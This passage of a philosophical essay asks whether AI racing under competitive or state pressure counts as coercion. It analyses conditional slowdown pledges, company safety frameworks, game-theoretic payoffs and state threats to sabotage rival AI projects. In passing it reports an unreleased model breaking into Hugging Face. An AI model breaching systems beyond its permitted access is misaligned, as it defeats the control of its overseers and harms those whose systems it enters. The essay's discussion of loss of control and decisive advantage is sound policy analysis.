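*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people respond to a racing rival. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each running a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2. But a winner who had made Unsafe choices could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with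 how often they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

These incentives resemble a developer's. In the 60% group, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each, and two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 27 each. But a player who always chose Safe against a rival who always chose Unsafe could expect about 5.

The main analysis covered 338 people in 172 pairs, who chose Unsafe 58.4% of the time on average. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would matter. Neither prediction held. On average, people chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time in the 90% group and 55.8% in the 60% group.

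The finding in the paper's title came from exploratory analysis after those predictions failed. A rival's last move was the most reliable predictor. For players who were about level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step a player was behind, but this was statistically significant in only one version of the analysis (p = 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 limit). After choosing Unsafe themselves, players who were ahead were instead estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating any of these patterns as proof of cause and effect.

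For companies, the experiment modestly supports the self-fulfilling objection, because players tended to answer unsafe choices with unsafe choices. It also supports the developers' claim that racing is tempting, but it can't show that racing is justified. Players chose Safe about four times in ten, so refusing was possible, and many people giving in to a pressure doesn't entitle anyone to do so. Above all, when there was a setback, only the winner lost money, and only a couple of pounds. An experiment closer to the developer's situation would make a bystander pay for the setback and see how many players still chose Unsafe.

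### What the pressed developer has to prove

To pass the choice prong, the developer in the April case would need to show four things, preferably with records made at the time.

1. The threat changed what it did. If its managers had already decided to cut the tests in order to beat another competitor, the rival's threat gave them an explanation but not a reason.
2. It looked for other ways out. It should be able to say whom it asked for computing power, what its lawyers advised, and why it could not have dropped features before it dropped tests.
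3. Refusing would have been unacceptable, and not only expensive. A company that would have grown by 20% instead of 60% has lost a great deal compared with its plans, but it could still have refused.
4. The danger to others was small enough, and its reasons strong enough, that it could defend its choice to the people at risk. It should also have taken the least dangerous way of giving in.

Developers who plead competitive pressure usually concentrate on this third point, and often show only that they would have lost a lot of money. Suppose a factory owner has been dumping poison in a river because proper disposal would bankrupt him and put his workers out of a job. That loss would be severe, and a decent government might help him, but he still may not dump the poison. The people downstream have no duty to sacrifice their health to keep his factory open. If even bankruptcy doesn't entitle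 him to endanger them, a developer can't justify endangering the public by pointing to lost market share.

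## A worked case: "we will slow down if you do"

The usual complaint about the AI race fails at step one because the rival demands nothing. A conditional pledge, which is a promise to slow down if and only if others do, gets past that step because the company making it asks its competitors to slow down and tells them that it won't if they refuse. Suppose company A makes such a pledge and company B hears it. If B slows down, can it claim that A coerced it? If B keeps scaling, does the pledge help to excuse B?

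### What the companies have promised

The clearest example is in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark about AI systems that could design their own successors. They wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, reads this as a market leader saying it is ready to halt its most lucrative work if its competitors do too.

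Anthropic said only that it expected to slow down, which is a prediction and so weaker than a promise. It also made this conditional on others slowing down and on someone first building a way to check that they had. Favaro and Clark thought the second condition would be hard to meet, because a company can hide a training run far more easily than a government can hide a missile silo. They named no competitor and did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. So a competitor that slowed down the next day could not have insisted that Anthropic follow.

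Amodei set out a fuller plan in September 2026, with three steps that companies and governments need not take in strict order.

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately, whatever its competitors did, and called on governments to require it of them.
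2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, bearing in mind how hard it is to verify compliance.

Only the first step is a promise, and it is unconditional, so it is not a proposal in the sense used here. Steps two and three describe what Amodei hopes others will join. He doesn't say what Anthropic will do if a particular company stays out, though readers can infer that it won't be the only company to accept strict limits on its speed. In November Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise depends on what Anthropic believes, whatever its rivals do.

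OpenAI has a condition that works the other way, letting it become less careful if a rival does. Its Preparedness Framework is the policy it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

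The clause may not last. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). But on September 1, OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 version to its new Astra model (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*).

The clause gives competitors no assurance, and gives the public only modest assurance about how OpenAI would lower its safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can reject the advice of its internal safety group. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review from April 2025, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards don't specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work.

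One could still read the clause as a proposal to competitors: keep your safeguards, or we will lower ours. Similarly, when a shop promises its customers to match any lower price, the shop across the street learns that cutting prices will win it little business. If the first shop makes the promise partly to discourage price cuts, it is also trying to influence its competitor. OpenAI has given no sign of such a purpose, and the word "may" leaves it free to do nothing. Without more evidence, the clause is an exception that OpenAI reserved for itself.

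### The two halves of the pledge

"A slows if and only if B slows" combines two conditionals.

- If B slows, A slows.
- If B scales, A scales.

Only the implied half of the pledge, "we won't slow down if you don't," could make it a threat, because it covers what happens if B refuses. Favaro and Clark state only the first half, but readers will infer the second. If a friend says, "I'll drive you to the airport if you pay for the gas," you don't expect a lift after refusing to pay. The essay also gives a reason for the second half, that a pause by one company would do little besides change who was in front.

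To compare the outcomes, suppose B values them as follows. The numbers are invented, and a higher number is better for B.

- Only A slows: 9. B takes the lead.
- Both slow: 7. B keeps its place, and everyone has more time to make AI safe.
- Both scale: 4. B keeps its place in a more dangerous race.
- Only B slows: 1. B falls behind, and the race goes on.

Without a pledge, this is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios described. If A slows, B gets 9 by scaling and 7 by slowing. If A scales, B gets 4 by scaling and 1 by slowing. B does better by scaling either way. The pledge rules out the two outcomes in which only one company slows. B must then choose between 7 for slowing and 4 for scaling, so it should slow.

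That works only if B believes the pledge. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that it is irrational to go first in an agreement when nothing can make the other side perform afterward. If B slows first and A breaks its word, B ends up with 1. If B thinks A will keep its word with probability p, slowing is worth 7p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 6p, and refusing is worth 4, so B should slow only if p is more than one half. Verification matters so much to Anthropic's version because it would raise p, or let both companies slow down at the same time.

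B also has to believe the second half of the pledge. If it thinks A will probably slow down anyway, it can refuse and hope for a payoff of 9. Let q be the probability that A slows despite B's refusal. Refusing is then worth 9q + 4(1 − q), or 4 + 5q, which is more than 7 if q is above 0.6. It is therefore harder for a company known to be cautious to make a conditional pledge work than for one that everybody expects to race.

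Suppose B replies with the same pledge. Each company has now promised to slow if and only if the other does. They keep their promises if both slow, but also if both continue to scale. A whole industry could make such pledges and keep racing without breaking them, so the companies also need a date, a trigger or someone willing to go first.

### Comparing refusal with the baseline

B would rather have 7 than 4, so the outcome to compare with the baseline is the 4 it gets by refusing.

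Without the pledge, both A and B would have kept scaling, so the predictive baseline is 4. Refusing leaves B no worse off than that baseline, so the pledge is an offer.

The moral baseline depends on whether A may scale (step two). Suppose that scaling with today's safeguards is wrong and that both companies have much the same safeguards. If both acted as they should, both would slow, so B's baseline is 7. Refusing leaves B at 4, so the pledge is a threat. If only A had a duty to slow, perhaps because its safeguards were much worse, B could permissibly scale alone. Its baseline would then be 9, and refusing would leave it even further below. If both may scale, both presumably would, so the baseline is 4 and the pledge is an offer again.

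In another case, only B has a duty to slow, because A's safeguards are adequate and B's are not. If both did as they should, B would slow, A would scale, and B's payoff would be 1. B does better than that even if it refuses A's proposal. A is therefore offering to give up a lead it is entitled to take.

The predictive baseline can also produce a threat if A had already decided to slow down. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold after the Hugging Face breach. Suppose A were in that position and announced that it would go through with its pause only if B paused too. B could have expected 9, but would now get 4 if it refused. A is like a man who has always cleared the snow from a shared driveway and says he will stop unless his neighbor helps. If she refuses, she loses something she was counting on, but he doesn't wrong her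 unless he owed her the work.

| Baseline | B's value at the baseline | B's value if it refuses | The pledge is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive, and A would have scaled | 4 | 4 | an offer |
| Predictive, and A had already decided to slow | 9 | 4 | a threat |
| Moral, and both companies may scale | 4 | 4 | an offer |
| Moral, and neither may scale | 7 | 4 | a threat |
| Moral, and only A must slow | 9 | 4 | a threat |
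| Moral, and only B must slow | 1 | 4 | an offer |

The order of the numbers matters more than their exact values. A company that is well behind might value a joint slowdown at only 3, because the slowdown would keep it in second place. On the usual predictive baseline, the pledge would still be an offer, but B would have no reason to accept it.

A company answering a charge of recklessness has to use the moral baseline, so B can call the pledge a threat only by claiming that it is wrong for A to scale. B will then usually have to admit that its own scaling is wrong too.

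### When the demand is only that B do its duty

Suppose B does admit that scaling is wrong. Then it is wrong for either company to scale, and A is threatening to keep doing something wrong unless B stops doing the same thing.

Suppose two factories both dump poison in a river, and one owner tells the other, "I'll stop if you stop. Otherwise I'll carry on." The first owner ought to stop anyway, and the people downstream can complain about him whatever the second owner does. But the second owner has a much weaker complaint, because he is poisoning the river too and could get the first to stop by stopping himself. B's complaint is weaker for the same reason. Its baseline of 7 assumed that B would slow down too, so B can get back to that baseline by slowing down, which it ought to do already.

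Immanuel Kant's view of the law gives A a stronger defense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant regarded coercion as a hindrance to freedom that can be justified when it keeps someone else from hindering freedom. If B's scaling violates people's rights, pressing B to stop could be justified for the same reason law enforcement is.

The first difficulty is that Kant was writing about the state, and A is a private company. Thomas Aquinas also reserved full coercive power for public authority, allowing the head of a household only lesser punishments. OpenAI argued in June 2026 that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules for AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The second difficulty is the penalty. A state that fines a speeding driver makes the road safer, but A is more like a police officer who says he will speed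 too unless the driver slows down.

A proper demand doesn't always make the threat behind it proper. In the *Shasta Water* case, the company could not use an unrelated prosecution to collect a debt, even a real one. The pledge is easier to defend because the threat and the demand concern the same conduct. White objected that a blackmailer lets money decide whether he reveals a secret, when money has no bearing on whether he should. B's conduct does have some bearing on whether A should slow down. If A is scaling to keep a less careful company from leading, that reason disappears once the other company stops. B's compliance would have no such bearing if A said, "We'll slow down if you sell us your chip division."

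But this defense doesn't cover a model that is too dangerous to build, because A's model doesn't become safer when B builds one too. By offering to slow down only if B does, A makes its own duty depend on B's behavior, and the people at risk can reasonably object.

B, as a company, still has trouble showing that the threat wrongs it, unless it has an agreement with A. On White's looser view, B has some complaint, because A is leaving it to B to make sure that A behaves. The complaint is small, since B was already responsible for half of the danger.

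### What the pledge could excuse

Suppose, despite all this, that the pledge did coerce B. A demanded that B slow down, so slowing down is what the coercion could excuse. If B had promised a customer a new model by spring, it could tell the customer that A had left it no choice but to miss the date.

If B goes on scaling, it can't use this excuse, because it refused the demand. A did say it would scale if B did, but that didn't force B to race. B already expected A to scale, and the pledge only added a way to make A stop. The pledge also weakens B's position. B used to be able to say that its rivals would race whatever it did, but now at least one rival has told it otherwise. To keep that defense, B has to explain why it didn't believe the pledge or couldn't accept it.

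A has a similar problem if B refuses to slow down and A then carries on. B has demanded nothing, and A chose the condition itself. A man who vows to keep drinking until his brother quits can't blame his brother for the next drink. The same applies to OpenAI's clause. If a rival releases a dangerous system and OpenAI lowers its safeguards in response, OpenAI will be using an exception it wrote, and the rival will have asked nothing of it. OpenAI could still argue that lowering them was justified, which is the purpose of its four conditions, but not that the rival coerced it.

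### Could B refuse?

On the choice prong, B can easily show that it was entitled to give in, because slowing down puts almost nobody in new danger. The main harms are delays to useful technology and losses for B's investors.

But B can usually refuse and stay where it was, at 4. In Feinberg's terms, the coercive pressure on B is 3 whatever the baseline, but the coercive burden varies with the baseline. With a baseline of 9, refusing leaves B worse off by 5 and complying by 2, for a burden of 7. With a baseline of 7, refusing leaves B worse off by 3 and complying leaves it no worse off. With a baseline of 4, refusing leaves B no worse off and complying leaves it better off. So the burden is heavy only if B was entitled to race ahead while A stood still.

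B could object that staying at 4 is unacceptable because a race between two unsafe companies might end in catastrophe. That is a good reason to slow down, but A's pledge didn't create the danger, and B's own scaling contributes to it.

B can also choose a middle course and slow down a little by itself. Felstead explains that this raises little concern under US antitrust law, which forbids certain agreements between competitors but doesn't stop a company from pausing on its own. For example, Anthropic announced a trial in which it will wait 14 days before using a new model in its own AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this rule, if the company kept it up, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. He estimates that delaying one pretraining run, the first stage of training a model, by six weeks would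 delay full automation by only two or three days. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and they suggest that modest steps taken alone gain little time and give up little of a lead.

Or B can adopt the unconditional part of A's plan. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Anthropic had committed to something similar two months earlier. It took no threat to get OpenAI to do this, though Anthropic's example may not have been the cause, since a White House accord also encouraged such steps.

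Accepting the whole pledge is legally riskier. US courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal whatever the reasons for it, and a joint pause has that form. When an association of engineers argued that competing on price would endanger public safety, the US Supreme Court rejected the defense. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause in AI development, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. He also describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The scheme would be easier to defend if each developer signed a separate contract with the same auditor, though it would still be legally risky. Verification, penalties for defecting and other features that would make a pause work are also evidence of an agreement.

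Even making the pledge carries some of this risk, as Valassis's earnings call did. But Anthropic named no competitor, price or date, and it wants a slowdown to protect the public.

A company therefore has a reasonable ground for refusing a joint pause when its lawyers advise against it. It could ask Congress for a law requiring every frontier developer to stop at certain thresholds, which would largely solve the antitrust problem because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. But antitrust law doesn't stop B from slowing down alone, so it doesn't excuse B for scaling as fast as it can.

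The choice prong could be met if A added a threat to the pledge. Suppose A rents computing power to B, as the rival in step three did, and threatens to break the contract unless B slows down when A does. B's claim of coercion could meet both prongs if B had no other source of computing power. But the coercion would come from the threat to break the contract, and it would still excuse B only for slowing down.

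## When the rival is a state

American arguments for going fast are often about China. On September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, President Donald Trump played down the idea. He said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*. A government that argues this way is in a similar position to the pressed developer, because it cites a rival's progress as its reason for not slowing down. (A government that presses its own companies stands in a different relation to them, because it has legal authority over them.)

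### What "lawful" means for a state

Unlike a company, a state makes the domestic laws that govern its AI program, so other states learn almost nothing from the fact that the program complies with them. For a state, "lawful" therefore has to mean lawful under international law, which consists mostly of treaties that states have accepted and customs that they treat as binding.

International law does little to limit how strong a state may become. In the 1980s the United States armed the contras, a rebel force fighting Nicaragua's government, and defended this partly by arguing that Nicaragua's military was excessive and proved its aggressive intentions. In its 1986 judgment, the International Court of Justice declined to consider whether that was true. It held that no rules limit a sovereign state's armaments except those the state itself has accepted, and that "this principle is valid for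 all States without exception". Many states have accepted treaties banning biological and chemical weapons, but no comparable treaty caps the training of AI models.

Ten years later, in an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (1996) concluded that declaring readiness to use force is an unlawful threat if using that force would be unlawful. A state may not threaten force to take territory or to make another state "follow or not follow certain political or economic paths". It may declare that it will defend itself, provided that the defense would be necessary and proportionate.

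This is close to Berman's test, with international law as the system of norms. The opinion was not binding, but none of the states that took part argued that a state may threaten force that would be unlawful to use. Some argued that possessing nuclear weapons is itself an unlawful threat. The Court replied that possession may show a readiness to use them, but this readiness is unlawful only if using them would be. A state is therefore much freer to build up its strength than to use that strength to back a demand.

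### A program without a demand

Suppose a state spends heavily on data centers and announces that it means to lead the world in AI, but asks nothing of anyone. A rival government then drops its own safety rules and says it had no choice. Its claim of coercion fails at step one, as the pressed developer's did, because the first state made no proposal, even if its plans put the rival in danger. In his remark about winning, Trump explains why he wants to race but doesn't tell China to do anything.

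Demands between states can be tacit. Nicaragua complained that American military exercises in neighboring Honduras were meant to intimidate it into accepting American political demands. The International Court of Justice was not satisfied that the exercises amounted to a threat of force. If they don't prove a tacit demand, neither does a new data center thousands of miles away, which is much weaker evidence.

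A build-up might still wrong a rival without any demand. Philosophers of war have thought hard about this, because they have to decide when a neighbor's preparations justify striking first. Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), argues that a state may do so when it faces what he calls a "sufficient threat". He is using the word for a danger that another state deliberately creates, whether or not it makes a proposal. He sets three conditions:

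1. The other state clearly intends to injure.
2. It is preparing actively enough to make that intention a real danger.
3. Waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, would greatly increase the risk.

Walzer says that states in this situation have been "forced to fight" and are victims of aggression, even if nobody has attacked them yet. "Forced" here, like Wertheimer's "coerced", implies that the other side has done wrong. Fear alone doesn't justify that conclusion, and neither do insults or boasts. Nor do the ordinary preparations of an arms race, unless they break a limit that the parties have formally or tacitly agreed to.

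Walzer's main example is the Six Day War of 1967. Egypt massed troops in the Sinai, expelled a United Nations force and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, said that if war came, the goal would be to destroy Israel. Walzer doubts that Egypt meant to start the fighting, but he thinks Israel was entitled to strike first because Nasser had intentionally put it in real danger.

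A national AI program seldom looks like this. Walzer stresses that Nasser's troop movements served no more limited goal, whereas a data center can train models for hospitals and offices as well as for an army. There is also little evidence of an intention to injure. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

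A pressed state needs much less justification to speed up its own program than to go to war, so one could object that these conditions are too strict. A state may usually match a rival's lawful program, just as a company may match a competitor's product. But it then has no need to claim that the rival wronged it, and it can't use the rival's conduct to excuse risks that it would otherwise have no right to take.

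The 18th-century jurist Emer de Vattel set a lower bar than Walzer. He looked for earlier signs of greed and ambition, a growth in power, and a refusal to give assurances about the future. By that standard, a state that had a record of aggression and refused to let anyone check its AI program would give its rivals a stronger complaint. Walzer rejects the standard because it could lead a country to kill soldiers who were doing nothing wrong. A state's refusal to give assurances is still a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that the state has wronged anyone.

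### Would a decisive advantage itself endanger others?

The best argument that a build-up could be wrong without a demand concerns a "decisive strategic advantage". The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this term for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its owner dominate the world completely. *Against racing to AGI* explains how AI might provide one. If AI systems could do most human work, the state that controlled them could pull far ahead economically and technologically, then turn that lead into military superiority.

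Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a rival's bid for superintelligence endangers other states whether or not the rival keeps control of its AI. Losing control would endanger everyone, and keeping it could let the rival dominate everyone else. They compare a state that alone possessed superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs. If they are right, Walzer's third condition would be easy to meet. A country can respond to a neighbor's tank purchases later by buying its own, but if it waits until a rival has a decisive advantage, it may never get another chance to respond.

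Some doubt that such an advantage is possible. Rendall and his co-authors cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that other states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others think spies would soon erase any lead. Rendall and his co-authors reply that even unjustified worries could make governments quick to attack in a crisis. This is a good reason to avoid frightening a rival, but it doesn't show that the rival's fear is "just fear" in Walzer's sense.

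A state with such an advantage might not intend to use it against anyone. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores how the United States could decide not to threaten its adversaries' existence, even if it had AI systems that let it overpower them. The aim is to make preventive war less likely, and the adversaries might need to trust this restraint only until their situation improved. If they could trust it, Walzer's first condition would not hold.

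Other peoples would still be at the stronger state's mercy. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. On that view, a state with a decisive advantage that nobody could check would wrong other peoples even if it never used that advantage.

This is a serious argument, but it does little to justify a government's racing. It counts against holding unchecked power, not against every new model that might lead to it. It also applies to the government making it, so if it would be wrong for China to have this power over Americans, it would be wrong for the United States to have it over the Chinese. *Against racing to AGI* notes that the moral case for one country winning depends on its victory being much better for the world. Perhaps a democracy would use the power better, but Pettit's objection to kind masters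 would still apply.

### "Stop, or we will disable it"

Now suppose that a state runs its own AI program and also issues an ultimatum. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a scheme of this kind, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If any state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project. Since every state expects this, none should try. The danger of sabotage would also give states leverage to demand inspections of one another's projects. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the leading powers are already in this position.

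In describing the scheme, Hendrycks and his co-authors are only warning people about what governments may do, like L in Anderson's example, who tells M about N's plan. A government that declares its own readiness to sabotage a rival's project is making a threat. The scheme is meant to make each side's readiness common knowledge, so it involves a demand that everyone understands, and it passes step one.

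The second step is to determine whether carrying out the threat would be wrong. A military attack on another country's data centers would be a use of force, and ordering a state to abandon an AI program looks very much like dictating its economic path. The ultimatum would be lawful if the attack would be self-defense, but the United Nations Charter refers to self-defense against an armed attack, and training a model is not an armed attack.

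Sabotage that falls short of force isn't clearly lawful either. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that a state may not use coercion to control choices that another state is entitled to make for itself, such as its economic system. The Court treats an intervention as wrongful because it is coercive, while Wertheimer treats a threat as coercive because it is wrongful. Someone who relies on both could argue in a circle, so they need a reason other than coercion to think the sabotage would be wrong.

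Walzer's conditions for striking first can justify sabotaging a rival state's AI project. Suppose a government openly seeks a monopoly on world power and is about to achieve it. Other states could then argue that it intends to injure them, that it is actively preparing to do so, and that waiting would be disastrous. If they are right, disabling the project might be permissible, and threatening to disable it would not wrong the government. But if the government is training ordinary models for its offices, hospitals and army, both the sabotage and the threat would wrong it.

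These programs are hard to tell apart in practice. The philosopher Randall Dipert argues that the morality of preemptive and preventive war depends on how well justified a state is in believing that it is in danger. The deterrence scheme sets a lower standard, because a state can expect sabotage if any rival "believes it poses an unacceptable risk". Such beliefs will often be poorly grounded because, as Rendall and his co-authors point out, AI capabilities cannot be counted like planes or missiles, and current measures of them are imprecise.

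A demand for inspections is easier to defend than a demand to stop, because inspections would replace guesses with evidence. It also fits the reason for the threat, as White thinks a demand should.

The threatening state could also say that it is only enforcing a rule that protects everyone, but it has appointed itself the enforcer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, partly solves this problem by stating openly that "Protective Actions" may follow if a state tries to build superintelligence. This provision is meant to make the incentives clear and to spell out when such actions are acceptable. Force would be a last resort after diplomacy had failed, and would stop once the danger was gone.

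A state that signed such a treaty would have little ground to complain about a threat to enforce it. But the drafters also want to deter governments that see superintelligence as beneficial, some of which might never sign. A state can't be accused of breaking a rule it hasn't accepted, so threats against a state that hasn't signed would have to meet Walzer's conditions.

Whether the target has a reasonable alternative depends on whether the arrangement is mutual. If every leading state gives up its bid for dominance and admits inspectors, each can comply and still use AI in its economy. If only one state must stop while the state threatening it keeps developing AI, complying could leave it defenseless. In either case, a government that rushes to finish its project before anyone can sabotage it has refused the demand, as company B does when it keeps scaling, so it can't claim it was coerced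 into skipping safety tests.

### An offer to pause that lapses

In December 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, proposed a gentler approach. Lifland explains that the group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume that work "if, and only if" the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, and even then it would go as slowly as it could without losing.

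This differs from the companies' conditional pledge because the United States would pause first. China could see that the pause had begun, so it would not have to slow down based on an unenforceable promise. In return, it would have to negotiate instead of racing.

By the same calculation as for the pledge, this is an offer on the predictive baseline if the United States would otherwise have kept racing. Ending the pause would not be a threat, even if China had come to count on it and lost something when it ended, because the United States would have announced from the start that the pause might end.

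Under the plan, the United States would also look for ways to slow China down if it resumed. If those measures went beyond what it would have done anyway, refusing would leave China worse off than it would have been without the proposal, and the proposal would be a threat as well as an offer. Whether that threat would be wrongful depends on the measures. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that a state need not go on trading with another unless it has agreed to. It also found that the 1985 American trade embargo on Nicaragua breached a friendship treaty between the two countries. Refusing to sell chips to China would therefore not normally wrong it, but breaking a trade agreement could.

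The reaction to Amodei's essay in September shows how such an offer might look from Beijing. Amodei wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, but also that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei urged Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad.

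China's commerce ministry criticized the essay, and a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI. He also called on all parties to promote open and inclusive development together, according to *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The state-run Global Times dismissed the essay in an editorial. These official statements are better evidence of how China wanted to present the dispute than of what its leaders planned.

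In the remarks Xinhua reported, Guo did not accuse the United States of making a threat, and under the definitions used here he would have had no basis to. Amodei is not the government, and the restrictions he wanted were not a penalty for refusing to slow down, since he wanted them to continue either way.

But that makes the invitation less attractive. Asking a rival to slow down while you deny it the best chips can sound like asking it to accept second place. The United States could improve its offer by promising to relax some restrictions if China accepted inspections. China would be no worse off for refusing, because it already can't buy the chips.

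Amodei and the AI Futures Project also disagree about whether a pause is sensible. In November Amodei wrote that pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland replies that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so some agreement with China is probably necessary. If Lifland is right, winning the race wouldn't make Americans safe, and it is much harder to call racing the only reasonable choice.

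### What a government can plead

A government has more at stake than a company because it owes its citizens protection, and losing a race might cost them their independence. It also has fewer places to go for help. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and China and the United States can each veto enforcement by the United Nations Security Council. Walzer thinks states are probably forced to fight sooner than individuals in a settled society would be, because states have no police to call.

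A government can also complain about a catastrophic risk in a way that a company can't, because it represents the people at risk. In the *Trail Smelter* case, the United States complained that fumes from a Canadian smelter in British Columbia were damaging property in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible, ruling that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. A dangerous AI program could wrong people abroad in a similar way. But the tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of injury, and a risk of future catastrophe is harder to prove.

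On the other hand, governments have alternatives that companies lack. They can make every developer in their country slow down at once, and they can sign treaties without worrying about antitrust law. They also have duties to people outside their borders. If a government responds to a dangerous foreign program by racing, it endangers its own citizens, its rival's citizens, and people in countries that have no AI program at all.

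Governments may favor their own citizens, such as by building hospitals at home first, but this doesn't entitle them to risk everyone else's lives. Hendrycks and his co-authors recall that some scientists on the Manhattan Project feared that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. With eight billion people alive today, that would mean 24,000 expected deaths. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry that officials who fear falling behind a rival might accept a risk above 10%, or more than 800 million expected deaths.

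Whether a government really has no alternative depends partly on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys. In a simplified version of the model, the states are equally advanced, winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe reduces each state's payoff by C. A state that races always beats one that pauses, and if both do the same, each has an even chance of winning. If both race, either program could independently cause the catastrophe.

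- If your rival pauses, pausing too is worth 0.5, and racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. Racing is better only if C is below about 2.3.
- If your rival races, pausing is worth −0.15C, because your rival could still cause a catastrophe. Racing too is worth about 0.36 − 0.28C, because the chance that neither program fails is 0.85², or about 72%. Racing is better only if C is below about 2.8.

A government should race if it sets C below 2.3 and pause if it sets C above 2.8, whatever its rival does. Between those values it faces a stag hunt, so trust and negotiation matter most. The full model adds a case in which one state is ahead, where the leader may prefer to pause while the other state races to catch up.

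So a government may be right about its rival and still be relying on its own estimate of C when it says "we have no choice." Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a mutual pause are currently narrow but may be widening, as more experts and members of the public worry about losing control of AI. The states in their analysis consider only their own interests. A government that also counted deaths abroad would set C higher and more often conclude that it should pause.

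## What theories that do not require wrongdoing say about the same conduct

A company or government whose claim fails Wertheimer's test can reply that the test is too strict. Perhaps a rival can coerce without doing anything wrong, as a police officer seems to when he orders a gunman to drop his weapon. Several philosophers have defended non-moralized theories that allow this, but they disagree about what coercion requires instead. Four cases show how their theories differ.

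- Plain scaling: a rival builds and sells better models and asks nothing of anyone. A competitor cuts its safety tests to keep up.
- A conditional pledge: company A promises to slow down if and only if company B does, and B slows down.
- A state program without demands: a state announces that it means to lead the world in AI, and another government drops its safety rules in response.
- An ultimatum: a state threatens to disable another state's data centers unless it stops training advanced models, and the other state stops.

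### Theories that still need a proposal

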